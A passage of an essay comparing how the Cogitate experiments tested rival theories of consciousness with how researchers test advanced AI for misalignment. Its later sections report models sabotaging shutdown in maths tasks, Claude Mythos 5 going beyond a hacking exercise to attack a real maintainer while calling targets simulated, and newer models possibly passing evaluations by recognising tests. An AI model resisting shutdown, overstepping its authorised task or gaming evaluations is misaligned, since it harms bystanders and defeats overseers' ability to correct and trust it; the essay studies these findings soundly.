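Tononi, Boly and Koch saw the results as support for IIT. They argued that the first two predictions had succeeded, and that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness without the prefrontal cortex or a global broadcast. They accepted that the third prediction had not succeeded, but suspected that this was because there were too few electrodes in early visual areas. They also suggested that the predicted synchrony might occur in a slower rhythm than gamma.

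The slower synchrony in the data does not help them much, because it ended within about three-quarters of a second. The experiment also does not establish that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. Every participant had a working prefrontal cortex, which responded to the images, so the study could not show what people would experience without it.

Dehaene stresses that the prefrontal cortex did show a brief burst of activity that carried information about the image, even when the image was irrelevant. He thinks IIT got too much credit for the sustained activity at the back of the brain. Visual neurons respond to images even under general anaesthesia, so any physiologist would have predicted it, and GNWT's supporters can attribute it to unconscious processing. He also complains that the experiment never compared seen images with unseen ones, so there is no way to tell which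 activity was conscious.

Dehaene says that the second burst, which did not appear, was never a core prediction of GNWT. He argues that it should occur only if people consciously notice the image disappearing, and they may already have been thinking about something else. The consortium's 2023 protocol included the condition that people consciously detect the end of the image, so this defence was not purely an afterthought. But the agreed criterion for failure omitted that condition, and everyone had proceeded as though people would notice a face vanishing from the middle of a screen. GNWT's defence came to depend on this auxiliary assumption, which the agreement had left unchecked.

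Ferrante and colleagues find the missing burst surprising because a blank screen clearly changes what someone experiences, and a workspace that holds the contents of consciousness should register that change somehow. They regard the missing burst as the most serious problem for GNWT, and the lack of sustained synchrony as the most serious one for IIT. But they decline to give a verdict on the theories and invite readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Floris de Lange, a member of the consortium, told Radboud University more bluntly that both theories were partly wrong.

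Alex Lepauvre, Dehaene and two colleagues have since tested the explanation about attention. People are slower at a task if the previous one still occupies them, and the researchers used this delay to measure how long the Cogitate images occupied people. Dehaene reports that the appearance of an image slowed people's responses to a sound, even when the image was not a target. Its disappearance had only a very small effect, which could be due to expectation.

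Lakatos would have counted this in GNWT's favour, because its supporters used their repair to predict something new and then mostly found it. It is unlikely to persuade supporters of IIT, though. The delay shows how long an image takes up some shared mental resource, and an IIT supporter can agree that this lasted only a moment but still hold that the person went on seeing the image.

### Was it a severe test?

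Negro (2024), in *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, argues that people should not treat the Cogitate study as an *instantia crucis*, Bacon's Latin name for his fingerposts. He uses the philosopher Deborah Mayo's standard, by which a hypothesis passes a severe test if the result is very probable when the hypothesis is true and very improbable when it is false. This is more demanding than a high likelihood ratio between two theories, because "false" covers every alternative, not just the rival in the experiment.

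Negro's example of a severe test is the measurement of how much the Sun bent starlight, made during the 1919 solar eclipse. Einstein's theory predicted a bend of 1.75 seconds of arc for light passing the Sun's edge, and Newton's predicted 0.87. The two expeditions reported 1.98 ± 0.18 and 1.61 ± 0.45. The first figure is far from Newton's value, but the second is within two error margins of it.

The Cogitate predictions were much less distinctive. Several theories besides GNWT hold that conscious perception requires the prefrontal cortex. Higher-order theories, for example, hold that a perception becomes conscious when the brain also represents itself as having it, and some versions locate that representation in the prefrontal cortex. Recurrent processing theory holds that feedback loops within the visual areas are enough for consciousness, so its supporters, like IIT's, expect to find conscious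 content at the back of the brain. Decoding images from either region would therefore not have been very unlikely even if GNWT or IIT were false.

Negro concentrates on the first prediction, where his argument works best. The argument also applies better to successful predictions than to failed ones. If five theories predict the same result, observing it gives little reason to favor any one of them over the others, but not observing it counts against all five. Ferrante and colleagues similarly write that the poor prefrontal decoding also challenges the higher-order theories that share GNWT's prediction. The prediction of sustained synchrony was more distinctive of IIT, so its failure counts mostly against IIT.

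Negro thinks that scientists can reasonably keep a theory's core after a failed prediction, as Lakatos argued, but that the result still limits what they can do next. They can question the methods, though this should be difficult because they agreed to them beforehand, or they can change the theory. One change to GNWT that the consortium raises is that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only abstract features such as category. This would substantially weaken the theory's claim that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts every conscious content.

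Negro also wants to judge predictions by how bold they are and how closely they are tied to the theory's core. On that basis, IIT's success with sustained activity was modest, as Dehaene says. The second prefrontal burst was a much bolder prediction, so GNWT would have gained a lot of support if the analysts had found it.

The consortium argues that agreement in advance makes failures harder to explain away. Before anyone collected data, the leaders of both theories had accepted the combination of fMRI, MEG and electrodes as the most conclusive approach available. Both sides still explained their failures away to some extent, but because the predictions were on record, anyone can see exactly what each side gave up and which assumption it blamed. Arago's contemporaries had no record of what a supporter of the particle theory would accept as a fair test of the speed of light in water.

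### The follow-up experiments

The consortium designed a second experiment that compares seen and unseen images, as Dehaene wanted. *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes the method. Participants play an absorbing video game while faces and objects occasionally appear in the background. On a third of the trials, the game stops half a second after the image appears, and participants report whether they saw anything. The researchers train a program on those trials, then use it to sort the remaining trials into seen and unseen without asking the participants.

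Dehaene showed early results in his lecture. Brain signals linked to awareness began about 0.2 seconds after the image. A later wave, the P3b, came only after the game asked people to report. Supporters of GNWT once proposed the P3b as a signature of consciousness, but Dehaene now accepts that people can be conscious of something without it. The Cogitate Consortium's *Publications* page listed no full results as of September 2026, so it is too early to say whether the experiment favours either theory.

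Another group plans to test the theories in macaques and mice. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published the plan in February 2026 as *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Its authors include Tononi, Koch and Lionel Naccache, a collaborator of Dehaene's. The group will record from individual neurons and interfere with the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in the macaques and, in the mice, light that can silence chosen neurons. Interfering with the prefrontal cortex addresses the main gap in IIT's claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness.

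The plan already contains a revised GNWT. The revised theory no longer directly predicts a burst when the stimulus ends, and it can pass without one. In the new version, the workspace actively maintains the content for as long as the person or animal is conscious of it, whereas in the version that Cogitate tested, activity fell back to baseline while the person was still seeing the image.

The rules for the interference test sometimes allow both theories to pass. In mice, GNWT passes if silencing the prefrontal cortex makes it harder to decode the stimulus from the parietal cortex, which lies further back. IIT passes if the stimulus can still be decoded above chance from the parietal and sensory areas. If accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, with chance at 50%, both theories could pass. The test would separate them only if accuracy fell to chance or did not fall at all.

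The researchers also have to assume that the animals consciously perceive the stimuli, which they can't confirm by asking. Gibbons and colleagues say they will not treat their results as definitive proof for or against either theory.

Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) argue in their review *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that experiments across the field can challenge two theories without telling them apart, because theories often make the same predictions about the same measurements. To decide between two theories, researchers need a measurement for which they predict opposite results. A result that one theory predicts and the other doesn't address isn't enough.

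In the Cogitate study, IIT's supporters predicted sustained activity at the back of the brain and GNWT's predicted bursts at the front, but a brain could show both or neither. The reviewers found few better tests. One candidate would test a theory that consciousness helps settle conflicts over voluntary muscles, but not conflicts confined to the body's automatic functions. Other theories may imply that people can be conscious of the automatic conflicts too. Researchers can't yet run that test because they have no validated way to tell, without asking, whether someone is aware of a signal from inside their body.

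## Could an experiment show whether advanced AI is misaligned?

AI developers and governments have to decide within months whether a new model is safe to release, whereas scientists can leave the dispute over consciousness open for decades. Many developers and governments would like an experiment that would settle the question of safety. They worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend. The form they fear most is scheming, in which the system pursues such ends covertly and strategically.

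A test for misalignment has to show what a model will do when it gets the chance, while a test of ability only has to show what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, describes misalignment tests as "still nascent" in *Investigating models for misalignment*.

### What the evidence is supposed to decide

As early as 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, hoped that evidence would gradually show how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. *Core views on AI safety* left open three possibilities: existing techniques might be nearly enough, success might take much more research, or the problem might have no solution. If the evidence pointed to the last, the company would try to warn the world. It also conceded that the last possibility could look like the first until very powerful systems exist.

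Researchers at Anthropic still treat the question as open. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but expected alignment to get substantially harder. Jan Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that "agentic misalignment" fell to almost zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. The best-known test for it gives a model the chance to blackmail a fictional supervisor who plans to shut it down. Leike adds that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what the models produce.

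Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that such evidence can settle much. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they separate the time before an AI system could overpower humanity from the time after. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work on the first try in the second, because a failure would leave nobody to correct it. A system too weak to overpower humanity has a reason to behave well, which it loses once it is strong enough. Every earlier test therefore depends on the auxiliary assumption that the system will behave the same way after it gains that power.

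Critics of the book reply that AI systems gain power in steps, so weaker systems should fail in smaller ways first, while people can still study and fix the failures. That is plausible for clumsy misbehaviour, but much less so for a system that schemes well enough to wait. The argument also depends on researchers correctly working out why the early failures happened.

### Why did models resist being shut down?

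Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some of them sabotaged the shutdown and carried on.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports results from a paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who tested thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When instructed to comply with shutdown, o3 resisted 2% of the time and GPT-5 never did, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time.

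It is tempting to see a survival instinct here. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected a duller cause. The models had instructions both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and nobody had made clear which came first. For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they built a similar setup and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several sets of instructions:

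| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning of a shutdown, with an order to allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a threat to wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt by Gemini to save its work, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. In the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, over 500 runs each.

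Neither the threat to wipe the models nor a shutdown after the task provoked resistance. This counts against a strong drive to survive for its own sake, provided that the models took the threat seriously. A model that thought its deletion was part of a puzzle would lose nothing by complying, even if it valued survival. Gemini often suspected a trick. It wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in a third of its non-compliant runs under the original instructions, and in 89% of a smaller number of such runs with the advance warning.

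A reader of the post proposed a third explanation. The models might work out that staying on is useful for their task, and drop the idea only when a firm instruction overrides it. This also predicts full compliance under clear instructions and after the task is done, so the experiment could not distinguish it from confusion. Nanda answered that reasoning about one task was enough to explain the results, and that he no longer saw them as evidence that the models had a general tendency to preserve themselves. The reader replied that such reasoning was already worrying, because staying on is useful for almost any task.

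Members of Palisade have since said they never claimed the models had a survival drive, and they too think the models were mostly trying to finish the task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had therefore refuted a popular interpretation of the study that its researchers did not share.

Grok 4's behavior is the hardest for the ambiguity explanation to account for. Schlatter and colleagues told it to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its current task, and it still resisted 67% of the time. The rate fell to 2% only when they said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4. Thorstad points out that the problem is largely confined to this one model, and that nobody in the study was harmed if a model stayed on. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown when its actions were about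 to cause a catastrophe.

### Replaying a real attack

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connection on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it attacked the maintainer of an unrelated software project. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

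During the attack, the model referred to its targets as "personas". It may have mistaken a real person for a character in the exercise and would have stopped if it had known the person was real, or it may have used the word as an excuse and would have attacked anyway. In August, UK AISI described the evidence on this as mixed.

The two explanations predict different behaviour once the model has the facts. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task from just before the attack. This time, another AI system made up all the responses, and nothing could reach the internet. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The investigators inserted as many as sixteen statements into that summary, each indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet connection was real.

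Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials with the full sixteen additions. When the investigators instead asked it directly about the situation after about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds.

This seriously weakens the innocent explanation. If ignorance caused the attack, correct information should have made attacks rarer. The inference depends on the auxiliary assumption that the model believed the summary. The replay was in fact a simulation, and the model might have treated the new statements as more of the fiction. Its answers to the direct questions suggest that it did accept them, but what a model says when asked may differ from what guides it during a task.

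When the investigators added a section that forbade the attack, Mythos 5 went ahead in only 3 of 25 trials. So the model evidently read the summary and could act on it, even though information about who would get hurt had not stopped it.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that the model's reasoning leaned towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. When they asked models whether the maintainer was real, they found fifteen kinds of bad argument in the answers, all supporting the conclusion that the situation was simulated. One was that the date was 2026, so the world must be artificial. Another was that a responsible exercise would never target a real stranger, so this stranger could not be real. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation. However, the investigators drew up the list after reading the answers,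 when they already knew the truth, which makes bad arguments for the wrong conclusion easier to spot.

Five other models also attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. That finding depends partly on how the question was worded. When the investigators asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

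### How much is a pass worth?

AISI also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

The newer Claude models showed much more evaluation awareness, or recognition that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether Anthropic's apparent rapid progress came from better behavior or from models getting better at spotting the test. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might do worse where an attack is easier.

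Passing a test can be weak evidence that a model is aligned. Suppose, for illustration, that an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes 80% of the time because it recognises the test. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, so someone who was 50% confident that the model is aligned should be about 56% confident after it passes.

Repeating the test helps if the model has a fresh chance of being fooled each time. If a misaligned model has an independent 80% chance of recognising each version, ten passes give a likelihood ratio of 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, in favour of alignment. But recognition may be a fixed ability. Suppose eight in ten misaligned models recognise every version, and the other two recognise none and fail. Then the ratio stays at 1.25 however many versions the model passes.

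In this example, aligned models never fail, so a failure would be conclusive. But a real aligned model might fail if its instructions are confusing. If an aligned model fails 5% of the time and a misaligned one 20%, a failure favours misalignment by 4 to 1, while a pass favours alignment by only about 1.2 to 1.

The best way to make a pass more informative is to make the test harder for the model to recognise. If a misaligned model passed only 10% of the time and an aligned one always did, a pass would be ten times as likely from the aligned model. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a test setup, and none of the models they tested could reliably tell its records from those of real use. Developers will have to check this again for each new model.

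A model that suspects a scenario is fake can also look worse than it is. In 89% of runs of AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the responses it received were fabricated. They were, and the model might have acted differently against a target it believed was real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence. Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated, and OpenAI has found models describing their surroundings as simulated in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

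### What would count as scheming?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace also hoped to teach language to his own chimp, Nim, but he recorded and counted everything, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was a string of sixteen signs begging for an orange.

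Summerfield and colleagues, who also work at AISI, see the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to get help with a test designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing.

They also argue that the field has defined scheming but has no clear theory of what would be evidence for it. If a prompt tells a model to reach a goal at all costs, and the only way to do so is to disable its oversight, a model that disables it may be scheming or just following instructions. They suggest comparing such cases with harmless ones. For example, a researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert, then tell it that another is better. If the model wavers as much as it did in the oversight case, the sinister result came from the story in the prompt and not from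 anything special about the model's goals.

Mythos 5 is hard to classify because it deceived people outside the exercise, but did so in pursuit of the goal its testers had set. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably motivated to complete the task, which would make its conduct dangerous but not clearly scheming.

Measurements of misalignment can be unstable. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. Researchers usually have another AI model score the answers. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judge models and different treatment of borderline scores, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A reported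 rate of 5% may therefore be weak evidence of misalignment.

Gupta and colleagues want the evidence to match the type of claim, and they distinguish claims about a model's behaviour, the practical impact of that behaviour, and its internal causes. Careful counts can support the claim that o3 avoids shutdown in a particular setup. To show that it does so in order to survive, experiments must rule out the other causes, and Gupta and colleagues think the shutdown studies have not yet done that.

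Researchers who run these studies can reply that a warning doesn't require a complete explanation. After the July incident, UK AISI called the model's behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", and thought that was enough to justify attention. The incident also weakens the complaint about contrived stories, because AISI had designed the exercise to measure hacking skill, not to tempt the model into misconduct.

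A second reply is that researchers can study models they have deliberately made misaligned, known as model organisms. Hubinger, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, says they provide "a testing ground for iteration". Because researchers know these models are misaligned, they could also count how often they pass a test, a figure that was invented for the example above. The count would apply to other models only if accidental misalignment resembles the kind researchers create.

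Some of these researchers share the critics' concerns about method. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting instructions can produce interesting behaviour that reveals nothing about a model's motives. *Why Did My Model Do That?* recommends changing the prompt as the most effective way to check an explanation, but admits that it is hard to know what else the change affects. It therefore proposes combining methods that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

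### Has anyone said what would change their mind?

This field seems to have no agreement like the one the rival theorists of consciousness signed. The shutdown dispute offers the nearest thing to a shared test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda said that a survival drive should be clearest when a model faces deletion. Their critic expected reasoning about useful intermediate goals to get stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. Researchers could check this by giving successive models the same clear shutdown instruction and seeing whether they disobey it more often. But neither side named a rate of disobedience that would make it concede.

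Yudkowsky and Soares have less room to make such a bet, since they think good behaviour in weak systems is very weak evidence of alignment. They can hold without contradiction that a failure is strong evidence and a pass is weak evidence, as in the example with the 1.25 ratio. But if a failure would raise the probability of misalignment, a pass has to lower it at least slightly, so they can't treat a pass as no evidence at all.

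The same rule applies to optimists. Anyone who became more confident because of the near-zero scores Leike reported should have lost some of that confidence when Mythos 5 attacked a stranger.
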